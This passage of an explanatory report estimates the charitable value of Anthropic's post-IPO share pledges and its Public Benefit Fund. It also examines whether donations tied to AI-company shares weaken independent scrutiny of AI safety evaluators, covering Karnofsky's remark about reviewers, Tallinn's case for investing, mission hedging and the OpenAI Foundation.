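On the first day of trading, TechCrunch estimated that the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company match could bring in about $156 billion, not counting the founders' pledges. The fund's holding was in the prospectus, but TechCrunch had to estimate how many shares the employees had pledged.

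Anthropic set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Employees would have pledged about 183 million shares if the company matched every pledge at 3-to-1, or 550 million if it matched every pledge at 1-to-1.

The true number depends on the mix. Let *m* be the fraction of the reserve that matches pledges at 3-to-1. The number of pledged shares, in millions, is then

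550 × (*m*/3 + 1 − *m*).

TechCrunch put the pledges at about $23 billion at $95 a share, or about 242 million shares. That corresponds to an *m* of 84%. On this estimate, longer-serving employees pledged 154 million shares, which Anthropic would match with 462 million. Newer employees pledged 88 million, which Anthropic would match with the remaining 88 million.

A different mix would noticeably change the answer. If *m* were 70%, employees would have pledged 293 million shares, worth almost $28 billion at the same price.

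The fund holds 846.8 million shares. With the 242 million pledged shares and the 550 million matching shares, the total is 1.64 billion, so every $1 change in the share price changes the estimate by $1.64 billion. The price fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. On 3 December the shares closed at $121.04, a record close at the time, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026).

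| Billions of dollars | At $73.85 (low, 25 November) | At $83 (offer price) | At $95 (TechCrunch's price) | At $121.04 (close, 3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 62.5 | 70.3 | 80.4 | 102.5 |
| Employees' pledges | 17.9 | 20.1 | 23.0 | 29.3 |
| Company match | 40.6 | 45.7 | 52.3 | 66.6 |
| Total without the founders | 121.0 | 136.0 | 155.7 | 198.4 |
| Founders' pledges | 99.2 | 111.5 | 127.6 | 162.6 |

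The total without the founders rose by $77 billion in just over a week, an increase of about 40 times the funding in Manifund's table for 2026. A grantee that based its budget on a percentage of a donor's shares would have struggled to know how much money to expect.

Even these totals are correct only if donors and charities could sell at the market price. With the founders' pledges, the totals cover almost 3 billion shares, about three times as many as were sold in the offering. Selling them quickly would push the price down.

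Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. The numbers above add up to about 18% of the company's shares, counting options and other rights to new shares. Pledges made after September might explain the gap, or the company may have rounded up.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026 and owns all of it. The fund is a limited liability company, not a registered charity, so Anthropic's board has the final say over it unless the company arranges otherwise.

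Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors on that board, which oversees the fund. General shareholders elect the other three, and the founders have a majority of that vote. The trust's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they appoint new trustees themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

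The fund's legal form also affects what it must spend and disclose. An American private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year and publish a list of its grants. A foundation with $102 billion would have to spend about $5 billion a year. Anthropic's fund has no required payout and doesn't have to publish its grants. As a listed company, Anthropic has to report anything about the fund that is important to investors, but it doesn't have to name every grantee.

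Anthropic chose this structure for its flexibility. It might, for instance, make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The company says it will publish more about the fund's governance, as well as a report on its progress towards its public mission. By 23 November it hadn't announced when the fund would start paying out.

The fund could soon get much bigger. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board can choose to add another 2% of the company's shares. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, so the first threshold would be $124.50 a share, less than 3% above the closing price on 3 December. At that price, another 2% of the company would be worth around $45 billion. As of October, Anthropic hadn't explained how it would calculate later thresholds or whether it would cap the fund's holding, according to Business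 Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

AI safety groups may not receive much of this money. Anthropic's main example of what the fund might address is AI's effect on jobs. The company already does its own safety research, which it says has commercial value as well as public benefits and will stay inside the business. Its other recent commitments also favour causes besides AI safety. They include $200 million for AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. UA.News describes the $200 million as the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic announced it before the fund.

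The fund won't use its shares to pay for lobbying or political donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic makes political donations separately, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and backs candidates who support them.

If the fund paid a group that evaluates AI models, the conflict of interest would be more direct than with Tallinn or Moskovitz. Tallinn owns a small part of Anthropic and Moskovitz has moved his shares into a nonprofit, but the fund belongs to the company whose models the group would be evaluating.

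### How much may reach AI safety groups

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism. These organisations include charities that distribute malaria nets and groups that campaign for farm animals, so donations that follow the movement's advice can go to causes unrelated to AI.

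The movement's formal following at Anthropic also looks fairly small. More than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income to charity through Giving What We Can, which grew out of effective altruism, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the number who pledged is equal to around 1% of its workforce. But they may own far more than 1% of the employees' shares, because early employees usually get the most stock and Anthropic recruited many of its early staff from circles where such pledges were common. Gifts from early staff also get the larger match.

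At the 3 December price, the employees' pledges and the company match were worth about $96 billion, so even a small share would transform the AI safety field. If employees directed 5% of that to AI safety over ten years, it would be about $480 million a year, more than Coefficient spent on AI safety in 2025. At 20%, it would be $1.9 billion a year, slightly more than the total in Manifund's table for 2026. These percentages are only illustrations. Employees could also spend the money much faster if they think powerful AI is close.

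Transformer expects money to go to groups that do alignment research, develop practical policies or run evaluations that Anthropic uses to manage risk. It thinks groups that want to stop or pause AI development, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, will probably get little.

Advisers will influence many of these choices, because a busy engineer with $20 million to give away may not want to compare dozens of research groups. Coefficient Giving invites donors who plan to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Longview Philanthropy offers similar help. Coefficient's chief executive, Berger, said in July that the organization might grow a lot but that he didn't expect it to dominate.

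If employees give through advisers, the field may end up with more donors but not many more people deciding which groups deserve money. It would also be harder to tell whose money a grantee had received. In 2028, a group's funding from Coefficient might come partly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune and partly from Anthropic shares.

### Karnofsky's remark about reviewers

Karnofsky led the development of a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company published in February 2026. Anthropic recommended that major AI companies hire independent bodies to review their safety claims, and required these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

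Soon afterwards, Karnofsky pointed out a problem on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He said that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" (as quoted by Transformer) and could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might act as reviewers.

A reviewer can depend on Anthropic's success without owning its shares. Suppose a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic gets $4 million of its $10 million annual budget from Anthropic employees. It would comply with a rule that only banned owning shares. But a harsh review could annoy those donors, and a fall in the share price would leave them with less to give. In either case, the nonprofit might have to cut staff.

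Anthropic could also treat donations from employees as a financial interest. That would close the gap, but it might exclude many of the people who know how to do the reviews, especially if employees give widely. METR and some other groups already refuse part of this money. A reviewer could also limit such donations to a share of its budget, such as 5%, but it would first have to know which of its donors held Anthropic shares, and it might not know this when gifts come through donor-advised funds.

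Karnofsky described a possibility, and his remark doesn't show that any reviewer has gone easy on Anthropic. It is still useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. He works for Anthropic, he had led the policy that the problem complicates, and his wife may become one of the largest donors of this kind.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is OpenAI's original nonprofit. When OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the shares, worth around $130 billion at the time. The foundation already owns these shares, so they are a much more secure source of funding than a promise from Anthropic's founders, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes both companies as having pledged shares to charity. At the $730 billion valuation the newspaper reported in June 2026, a 26%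 stake would have been worth about $190 billion, or somewhat less if OpenAI had issued new shares since the reorganisation.

Anthropic owns its fund, whereas the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. At first after the reorganisation, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the business. Someone who helped decide which safety groups to support would also have helped oversee the company those groups might criticise.

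The foundation has stricter disclosure duties than Anthropic's fund. Its annual return must list its grants and directors. But the return covering 2026 may not appear until late 2027, so unless the foundation names the recipients sooner, outsiders could wait a year to learn who received the 2026 grants for AI resilience.

Manifund estimates the OpenAI Foundation's 2026 spending on AI resilience at $250 million, about 0.13% of the value of its stake in OpenAI. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the stake's value by about $1.9 billion, nearly eight times that spending.

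That interest matters most if the foundation pays a group to test OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities. The group's funder would then be a foundation whose wealth depends almost entirely on the company being tested, and which also appoints that company's directors.

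## The case that these ties weaken scrutiny

Many critics of the ties between safety donors and AI companies think these ties weaken scrutiny, meaning public evaluation, criticism or pressure for binding rules directed at a named company. Their concern is mostly about Anthropic. They expect a field that gets much of its money from Anthropic's investors, and soon from its founders and employees, to treat the company more gently than it should.

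In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US writes that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause in AI development, and that it did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests." She also says it lied to her. Her post gives no evidence of Open Philanthropy's motives.

Other critics make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article on Substack, summarises an essay that describes a loop in which effective altruism sends talented people to AI companies, they become rich from the companies' success, and they donate through the movement's own charities and advisers to groups that evaluate the same companies. Groups whose work is compatible with the companies' plans find it easier to raise money.

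These ties could weaken scrutiny even if everyone acts in good faith. Donors can fund work they believe in, grantmakers can pick the strongest applicants, and researchers can choose projects that look achievable. These choices could still leave very few people investigating whether Anthropic should be stopped.

Critics argue that an evaluator must be able to survive publishing something that would badly hurt its funders' interests, even if it is fair for a community to fund what it believes in. A group could lose that ability without anyone noticing until Anthropic behaved badly.

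There are at least five ways this could happen. They don't depend on one another, so each needs its own evidence.

### Funders choose groups that suit the company

A funder that can choose groups that already agree with it doesn't need to influence what they write. Transformer reports that Karnofsky has argued for reducing risk in ways that let companies keep up their pace. A donor who accepts that argument will support evaluations and technical research, and will probably turn down campaigns for a halt. Critics see this as motivated reasoning, because the approach also suits people who own Anthropic shares. A forum commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

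But a funder can also refuse a group on its merits. In the comments on Elmore's post, one reader thought the disagreement was mostly about how well a pause movement would work, how much safety work people can do inside AI companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. Another pointed out that a refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to narrowly missing the funder's standard.

Elmore had grounds for suspicion, because Moskovitz's shares and Karnofsky's marriage both gave Open Philanthropy a conflict of interest in 2023. But those conflicts don't show why Open Philanthropy turned her down.

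Her own funding is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which owning shares in an AI company stops donors from funding groups that oppose it. She says PauseAI US has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, the lead investor in Anthropic's Series A. Tallinn has therefore helped to pay for a campaign against what Anthropic does, though Coefficient might behave differently.

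### Grantees soften their criticism

A group that depends on one funder may avoid upsetting it. Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in January 2025 that many AI safety organisations got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. Few of them could replace that money quickly.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* uses Redwood Research to show how much such groups depend on a few large grants. Redwood reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The article acknowledges that the drop might reflect the end of a grant cycle. American nonprofits often have to record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it, so one year of low revenue doesn't show that a funder has lost interest. Coefficient has since given Redwood $36 million. Still, an organisation whose income swings this much has a strong reason to stay on good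 terms with its funders.

Future donations could have a wider effect, because Anthropic's founders haven't said who will get theirs and every group in the field can hope for some. Any resulting caution might be hard to see from outside. A researcher might write "concerns" instead of "failures", or put off an awkward project until next year.

Evaluators also depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let METR test such models, and could presumably stop if they disliked the results. Refusing donations wouldn't end that dependence. If METR did go easy on Anthropic, its need for access would be at least as plausible an explanation as money.

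The most direct reply is that other funders exist. METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual AI safety network. Governments also pay for some research, though one $10.9 million US government programme is a partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to the same article. Coefficient itself has asked for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets," according to Transformer, which suggests that it isn't trying to keep control of the field. But if most of the new donors work at Anthropic, grantees will have more funders without becoming less dependent on Anthropic's success.

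Some groups within the network also criticise Anthropic harshly. The Center for AI Safety got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the center published a statement called "MisAnthropic" the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". This was a particularly bad time for a group hoping for donations from Anthropic's staff to criticise the company. However, one outspoken critic can't show what quieter groups are leaving out.

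### Staff hope for jobs at the company

People who evaluate Anthropic may want to work there later. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both moved there from Open Philanthropy. A commenter on Elmore's post argued that someone whose chance of a large Anthropic salary depends on "not making a fuss" will be tempted to ignore campaigns for a pause.

Anthropic also recruits in this community. Nearly 30 of its employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab.

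The prospect of a job at an AI company could encourage or discourage criticism, depending on the kind. AI companies want to hire people who can find serious flaws in their models, so careful technical criticism may help a researcher's career, but demanding that Anthropic shut down probably won't. If job prospects influence what researchers say, they should discourage calls for binding limits much more than reports of bugs.

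Researchers' hopes of working at AI companies are a separate problem from donors' shares in those companies. Researchers would still want to work at Anthropic if Tallinn and Moskovitz had never invested in it, and an evaluator that refused all donations from shareholders in AI companies would still employ people who may want jobs at those companies.

### Friendship and shared belief make doubt costly

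People find it hard to tell their friends that their work endangers the world. Elmore was an effective altruism organiser for a decade and describes the community as "kind of my extended family". She writes that it forced her to choose between the community and doing what she thought was right. Others who see what happened to her might keep their doubts private.

Investment can add to this pressure because it looks like an endorsement. Tallinn has said that he hesitated before investing in Anthropic because it might signal approval. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, turned down a chance to invest, mainly for that reason. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

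Shared beliefs are harder to interpret, since they may be correct. People in effective altruism also often disagree in public. One commenter noted that PauseAI US had done very well in a vote by Effective Altruism Forum users on where to donate, though it narrowly missed the prize money. Elmore replied that younger and less involved members tend to like the idea of a pause, and that the opposition comes from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area.

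If she is right, people become less supportive of a pause as they get closer to the AI companies. Critics would attribute this to social pressure and money. But people close to the companies may know more about what a pause would involve, or may have moved closer because they already thought a pause was a bad idea. Following the same people over several years would help separate these explanations.

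### Some groups never start

Comparisons of existing evaluators leave out groups that never raised enough money to open, so the problem could be serious and is very hard to measure.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of Coordinal Research, which built tools for AI safety work. Coefficient declined Coordinal's request for $1 million. Coordinal's founder said the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them," and concluded that the field "systematically under-produces" the work he thinks it most needs. However, leading AI companies had released features similar to Coordinal's tools, so Coefficient may have thought the project was no longer worth funding. The case shows how much power one funder has, but it provides little evidence about bias towards Anthropic.

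Coefficient's growing role in starting organisations makes its judgement more important. In May 2026 it advertised for someone who would direct more than $30 million in their first year. It described a shift towards "strategy-driven creation of new grantees", which means looking for gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them. A funder that works this way could easily leave a gap unfilled, such as the lack of an organisation dedicated to investigating Anthropic, because its staff don't see it as one.

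The argument that groups can turn to other funders is especially strong here, because a small advocacy group doesn't need much money. PauseAI US had a staff of three and a projected annual budget of $440,000, and Elmore hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. A single wealthy donor could start several groups of that size without asking Coefficient. If no such donor appears, bias at Coefficient explains at most part of the lack of funding.

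### The comparison with drug evaluation

Critics often compare AI safety with medicine, where people have worried about this problem for much longer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* applies the comparison to SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. The article names Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on how it rates companies. SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

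SaferAI has nevertheless become more critical of Anthropic. The article says SaferAI has downgraded the company three times, but the listed scores fell only twice, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to about 1.7. Anthropic still consistently ranks first.

The article accepts that the ratings look rigorous but still objects, because "The arrangement is the problem, not the output." There is good reason to object, since readers can't know what score Anthropic would have received from a rater with a different funder. A score of 1.7 could be exactly right, or that other rater might have given 1.4. The low score therefore can't fully reassure readers, and a higher score next time would reassure them even less.

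American rules for drug trials mainly cover researchers' own shares and payments from the drug company, so they wouldn't obviously apply to a grant from one of the company's investors. This further weakens the comparison with medicine, because the article claims that a similar arrangement for a drug would trigger mandatory disclosure.

Medicine also tolerates much closer ties than the one between Tallinn and SaferAI. Drug companies routinely pay for trials of their own drugs, and the main safeguard is a regulator that can demand the data and keep a drug off the market. AI evaluators often have looser ties to the companies they judge, but few are backed by a regulator with similar powers. The comparison therefore supports regulating AI companies at least as much as it supports finding evaluators new donors.

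Transformer reports that Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, thinks paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He thinks competitive pressure will be hard to resist "unless there's accountability mechanisms for the whole industry." He would still be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry.

### The argument from appearance

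Even an accurate evaluation is of little use if people don't believe it. A forum commenter quoted by Transformer warned that groups taking money from Anthropic employees risk "losing public credibility" because opponents could portray them as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders."

On this argument, the ties can weaken scrutiny by raising suspicion of bias, even if there is none. Kevin Bass's allegations about METR spread even though nobody had shown that money from Anthropic shares reached it. An AI company facing stricter rules would have an obvious reason to repeat such claims about the groups calling for those rules.

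A standard based on appearance may be impossible to meet, because anyone can accuse an evaluator of bias, and the accusation hurts its credibility whether or not it is true. Strict rules don't fully prevent this. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes no money from frontier AI companies and doesn't currently accept personal donations from their employees, but critics can still point out that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient. The argument from appearance is strongest for groups that ask the public to trust their judgement, and weaker for researchers whose results others can reproduce.

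### What would count against this view

The view would be much weaker if groups that call for binding limits on Anthropic raised money as easily as similar groups that don't, especially from Anthropic's own employees. It would also be weaker if evaluators wrote about Anthropic in the same way before and after receiving money linked to it. If people who later joined Anthropic had criticised it as often and as severely as colleagues who stayed where they were, the prospect of a job there probably wasn't having much effect.

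A new funder with no stake in AI could test whether good groups are going unfunded by offering money for investigations of AI companies. If it received few strong proposals, bias among existing funders would be a poor explanation for the shortage of such investigations.

The best single piece of counter-evidence would be a case in which a group with Anthropic-linked funding published a finding that forced the company to withdraw a profitable model, and the group then kept its donors. That would show directly that the group could publish findings that cost Anthropic money without losing its funding, which critics think it can't do.

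None of this would answer someone who objects to the arrangement regardless of what the evaluators publish. That objection is about risk and public trust, so its supporters need to say what kind of funding would satisfy them. The claim that these ties weaken scrutiny is easier to test. Anthropic's employees will probably start giving on a large scale in spring 2027, so researchers could record what each group says about the company now and compare it with what the group says after the money arrives.

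## The case that investing in AI companies can serve safety

Jaan Tallinn fears that AI could wipe out humanity, yet he has invested in two of the companies trying hardest to build advanced AI. He argues that a careful investor takes the place of a careless one, that investors get a voice in the company, and that the profits can pay for safety work. He also thinks his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is when his shares should be worth the most. These reasons partly conflict, because he has to sell shares to spend the profits, and the shares he sells no longer give him a voice in the company or keep out a careless investor.

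### Displacing careless investors

Tallinn said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". This argument depends on whether the company would have raised the money anyway. A startup usually sells a limited amount of stock in a funding round, so if plenty of other investors want to buy it, $10 million from Tallinn replaces $10 million from someone else and the company raises no extra money. If buyers are scarce, his money lets the company hire more people and buy more chips.

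In an online exchange with critics, Tallinn wrote that prominent AI founders have "no trouble raising funds", and that without him venture capitalists would most likely have backed Anthropic from the start. He thought the founders might have got a better price for their shares that way, but chose investors like him to limit the influence of venture capitalists' desire for profit on their early strategy. One critic argued that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, but later accepted that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

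If so, Tallinn's money didn't speed Anthropic up much. It only changed who owned the shares, so any benefit had to come from his influence or from what he did with the profits. *Impact investing report* (Hillebrandt and Halstead, 2018) treats displacement as a problem for people who invest to do good, since they may just replace someone else's money, even in young private companies. Tallinn was trying to displace other investors. But those investors kept their money and could have put it into another AI company.

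Tallinn also gave Anthropic the approval of a well-known safety donor, which a venture capitalist couldn't easily have provided. He accepts that this may have helped the company recruit its first staff, though he isn't sure. He told the podcast host Steve Hsu that he tries not to accelerate AI companies and is "always like a small investor". His 1% of DeepMind fits that description, but he led Anthropic's first big funding round.

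Another objection is that any investor or engineer could justify their choice by saying that someone else would have put up the money or taken the job. Tallinn called this a fair criticism from the perspective of functional decision theory, which roughly tells people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubts that the theory applies here, because people reason too differently for one person's choice to determine many others'. But people also copy each other, and Tallinn says that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have policies similar to his.

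### A voice at Anthropic

Tallinn could have had more formal power at Anthropic, but he told Hsu in April 2026 that he hadn't wanted a board seat because it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Semafor reports that he instead argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

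There is little sign that Tallinn's access changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic didn't sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. By 2026, Tallinn told Hsu, each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as the board grew, and decisions were moving too fast to follow from a distance. Anthropic had recently delayed the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Tallinn praised the delay but said he had no direct part in it. He added that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

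Private advice can matter without leaving a public trace. But Tallinn would know about it, and he claims very little influence.

### DeepMind's safety terms

The sale of DeepMind to Google in January 2014 was a more ambitious attempt to secure influence, because it put safety terms in a contract. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board as part of the deal, according to *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that the two companies also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. An anonymous source told him that the agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence, if DeepMind ever created any. The terms also prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property.

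On paper, this was far stronger than an investor's advice. But the companies didn't reveal who sat on the board. Another source told Hodson that its members included all three of DeepMind's founders, so some of the people overseeing the technology were also building it.

DeepMind's health division had weaker protection. One member of its independent review panel, Mike Bracken, quit in 2017 because he suspected the panel was mostly window-dressing, according to people familiar with his departure. The panel's head disagreed. In November 2018, Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice. The move showed how easily Google could take over the rest of DeepMind, though it didn't break the Review Agreement, which, as Hodson describes it, covered only artificial general intelligence. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google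 Brain, its other AI lab, and it isn't clear whether the Review Agreement survived.

These terms are weak evidence that investors had influence. Hodson credits Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, with negotiating the sale and doesn't mention Tallinn. Semafor reports that Tallinn was on DeepMind's board, so he may have encouraged the terms. But he no longer owned any of DeepMind when Google began absorbing parts of it, so he had no vote. DeepMind itself would have struggled to enforce a contract against Google, which owned all of it.

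### Profits for safety work

Tallinn sums up his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". At the offer price, his estimated stake in Anthropic was worth about 260 times what he had paid, according to CzechCrunch.

Suppose 90% of his money displaced other investors' money, and he gives all the proceeds to safety work. Each dollar he invested would have given Anthropic an extra 10 cents and safety work $260. The policy would do more harm than good only if an extra dollar for Anthropic in its first years did more than 2,600 times as much harm as a dollar of safety grants does good.

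That is possible, because early money can matter a great deal to a new company and safety grants can backfire. Tallinn told Hsu that much technical safety research has also helped companies make their models more capable. But the return on his Anthropic investment looks more impressive in hindsight than it would have in advance, because he had invested in more than 100 startups by 2023 and few companies grow like Anthropic. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reports that he didn't expect Anthropic to be profitable. If so, he can't have invested in 2021 mainly in the hope of paying for safety work.

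Timing is a bigger problem. When a critic asked Tallinn whether he had taken any profits out of Anthropic yet, he replied that illiquidity (being unable to sell easily) was "a big constraint" on his giving. He conceded that his policy "does not work too well" if advanced AI arrives very soon. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which handles about half of his giving, grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, but he said that illiquidity and cryptocurrency prices had limited them.

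Anthropic's listing makes this much less of a problem, though not immediately. The restriction on selling could last until November 2027. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). If that happened in June 2028, Tallinn would have had about seven months to sell his shares and spend the money. He could make large grants, but new research groups would struggle to hire people and produce useful results that quickly. If it took ten years, he would have time to fund a great deal of work. At the offer price, his estimated stake was worth more than eight times the AI safety funding in Manifund's table for 2026.

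Selling would also undo the benefit of displacing investors who care less about safety. If Tallinn sells his shares on the Nasdaq, the new owner may not care about safety at all. This loss is small if the shares give him little influence anyway.

### Mission hedging

In his exchange with critics, Tallinn wrote that his philanthropy is "more needed in the worlds where AI progresses faster". Roth Tran (2015), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, developed a general version of this argument, which she calls mission hedging. She argues that a charity that fights lung cancer may do better to buy more tobacco shares than to sell them on principle or treat them like any other investment. If smoking increases, the shares should rise when the charity needs more money.

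In her basic model, a foundation first chooses its investments. An unpredictable event then determines both the amount of harmful activity and the return on each investment. Finally, the foundation spends what it has on reducing the harm. Let *U*<sub>A</sub> be the good done by one more dollar, and let *r*<sub>j</sub> and *r*<sub>k</sub> be the returns on two assets. For each dollar of endowment, the benefit of shifting slightly from asset *k* to asset *j* is proportional to

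Cov(*U*<sub>A</sub>, *r*<sub>j</sub> − *r*<sub>k</sub>) + E[*U*<sub>A</sub>] × E[*r*<sub>j</sub> − *r*<sub>k</sub>].

The first term is a covariance, which is positive if asset *j* tends to beat asset *k* when an extra dollar does the most good. The second term favours the asset with the higher expected return, which any investor would also prefer.

For example, suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar of safety funding does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. A fund worth $100 in both cases does 200 units of good on average. AI shares worth $160 if progress is fast and $40 if it is slow are also worth $100 on average, but they do an average of 260 units of good.

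Now suppose that a dollar does one unit of good if progress is fast and three if it is slow. The ordinary fund still produces 200 units, but the AI shares produce only 140. This could happen if AI advanced so quickly that donors had no time to spend their money well. Mission hedging therefore makes sense if faster progress would increase the danger but still leave time for grants to help.

Roth Tran's basic model also assumes that buying the shares doesn't itself increase the harm. Her evidence for this mostly concerns shares that investors buy from each other. In one study she cites, environmentally minded investors could push a polluting firm to become cleaner by avoiding it only if they made up at least 20% of all investment in the firm. Anthropic's Series A was different because the money went straight to the company, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and the others together bought roughly a fifth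 of it.

Donors can get a similar hedge in ways that are less likely to help an AI company. Roth Tran suggests keeping the holding small compared with the company, or buying other assets whose value rises with the company's. A donor could buy Anthropic shares from another investor, or shares in a company that makes AI chips. A mixture of holdings would also be a better hedge than Anthropic shares alone. If a reckless rival overtook Anthropic, Tallinn's shares could fall just as safety work became more urgent.

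### "Plan A failed"

Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the beginning. He told Semafor that he liked the idea of a safety-focused company but also saw it as "proliferation", since another competitor could speed up the race. By April 2023 he had concluded that his original strategy, which he called "Plan A", had failed. He complained that AI companies were worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. He still thought Anthropic was much more careful than other labs, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train new models.

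In the exchange with critics, he wrote that he had tried to imagine a world in which he hadn't invested in Anthropic, and it didn't seem obviously better. That could be true even if his investments failed to make AI companies cautious, since they may also have done little to speed the companies up.

Since then he has put more effort into restricting AI companies from outside. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad support from scientists and the public. Tallinn told Hsu that efforts to influence legislation had made little progress with the current US administration, so he was now trying to build public demand for rules. He also supported *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, and his fund has given money to PauseAI US.

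SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow the development of frontier models. This partly answers Tallinn's complaint about public silence. But it is weak evidence that his investment served safety, because two months earlier he had said his voice in the company was shrinking.

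### Warnings that cost money

A warning may be more believable from someone who would lose money if people acted on it. Tallinn told Hsu that a financial interest is the most obvious reason for people to dismiss AI risk. He argues against his own, since a halt to AI development would probably reduce the value of the shares that make up most of his fortune.

But a warning costs its author little if it is unlikely to change anything. If a halt would cut Tallinn's $15.6 billion stake in half, and his campaigning makes a halt 0.1 percentage points more likely, his expected loss is $7.8 million. That is less than a quarter of what he is giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. His grants are therefore better evidence than his warnings that he means what he says.

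Warnings from AI companies are harder to interpret. Fudan University notes that Anthropic called for a pause days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to list its shares. A warning that AI may soon improve itself is also a signal to investors that the technology is powerful, and a coordinated pause would hold back Anthropic's competitors too. Tallinn told Hsu that company leaders who acknowledge the danger recruit talented people more easily, since many of those people take it seriously. But he is fairly sure that many of these leaders believe what they say.

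## The charge that safety money favours one company over its rivals

Some officials and rivals of Anthropic say safety money pays for campaigns to regulate AI companies, and that these campaigns favour whichever company the donor has a stake in. They disagree about whether that company is Anthropic, Musk's xAI or any firm already at the frontier. Other critics make the opposite complaint, that safety money protects AI companies.

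### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023, POLITICO's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI.

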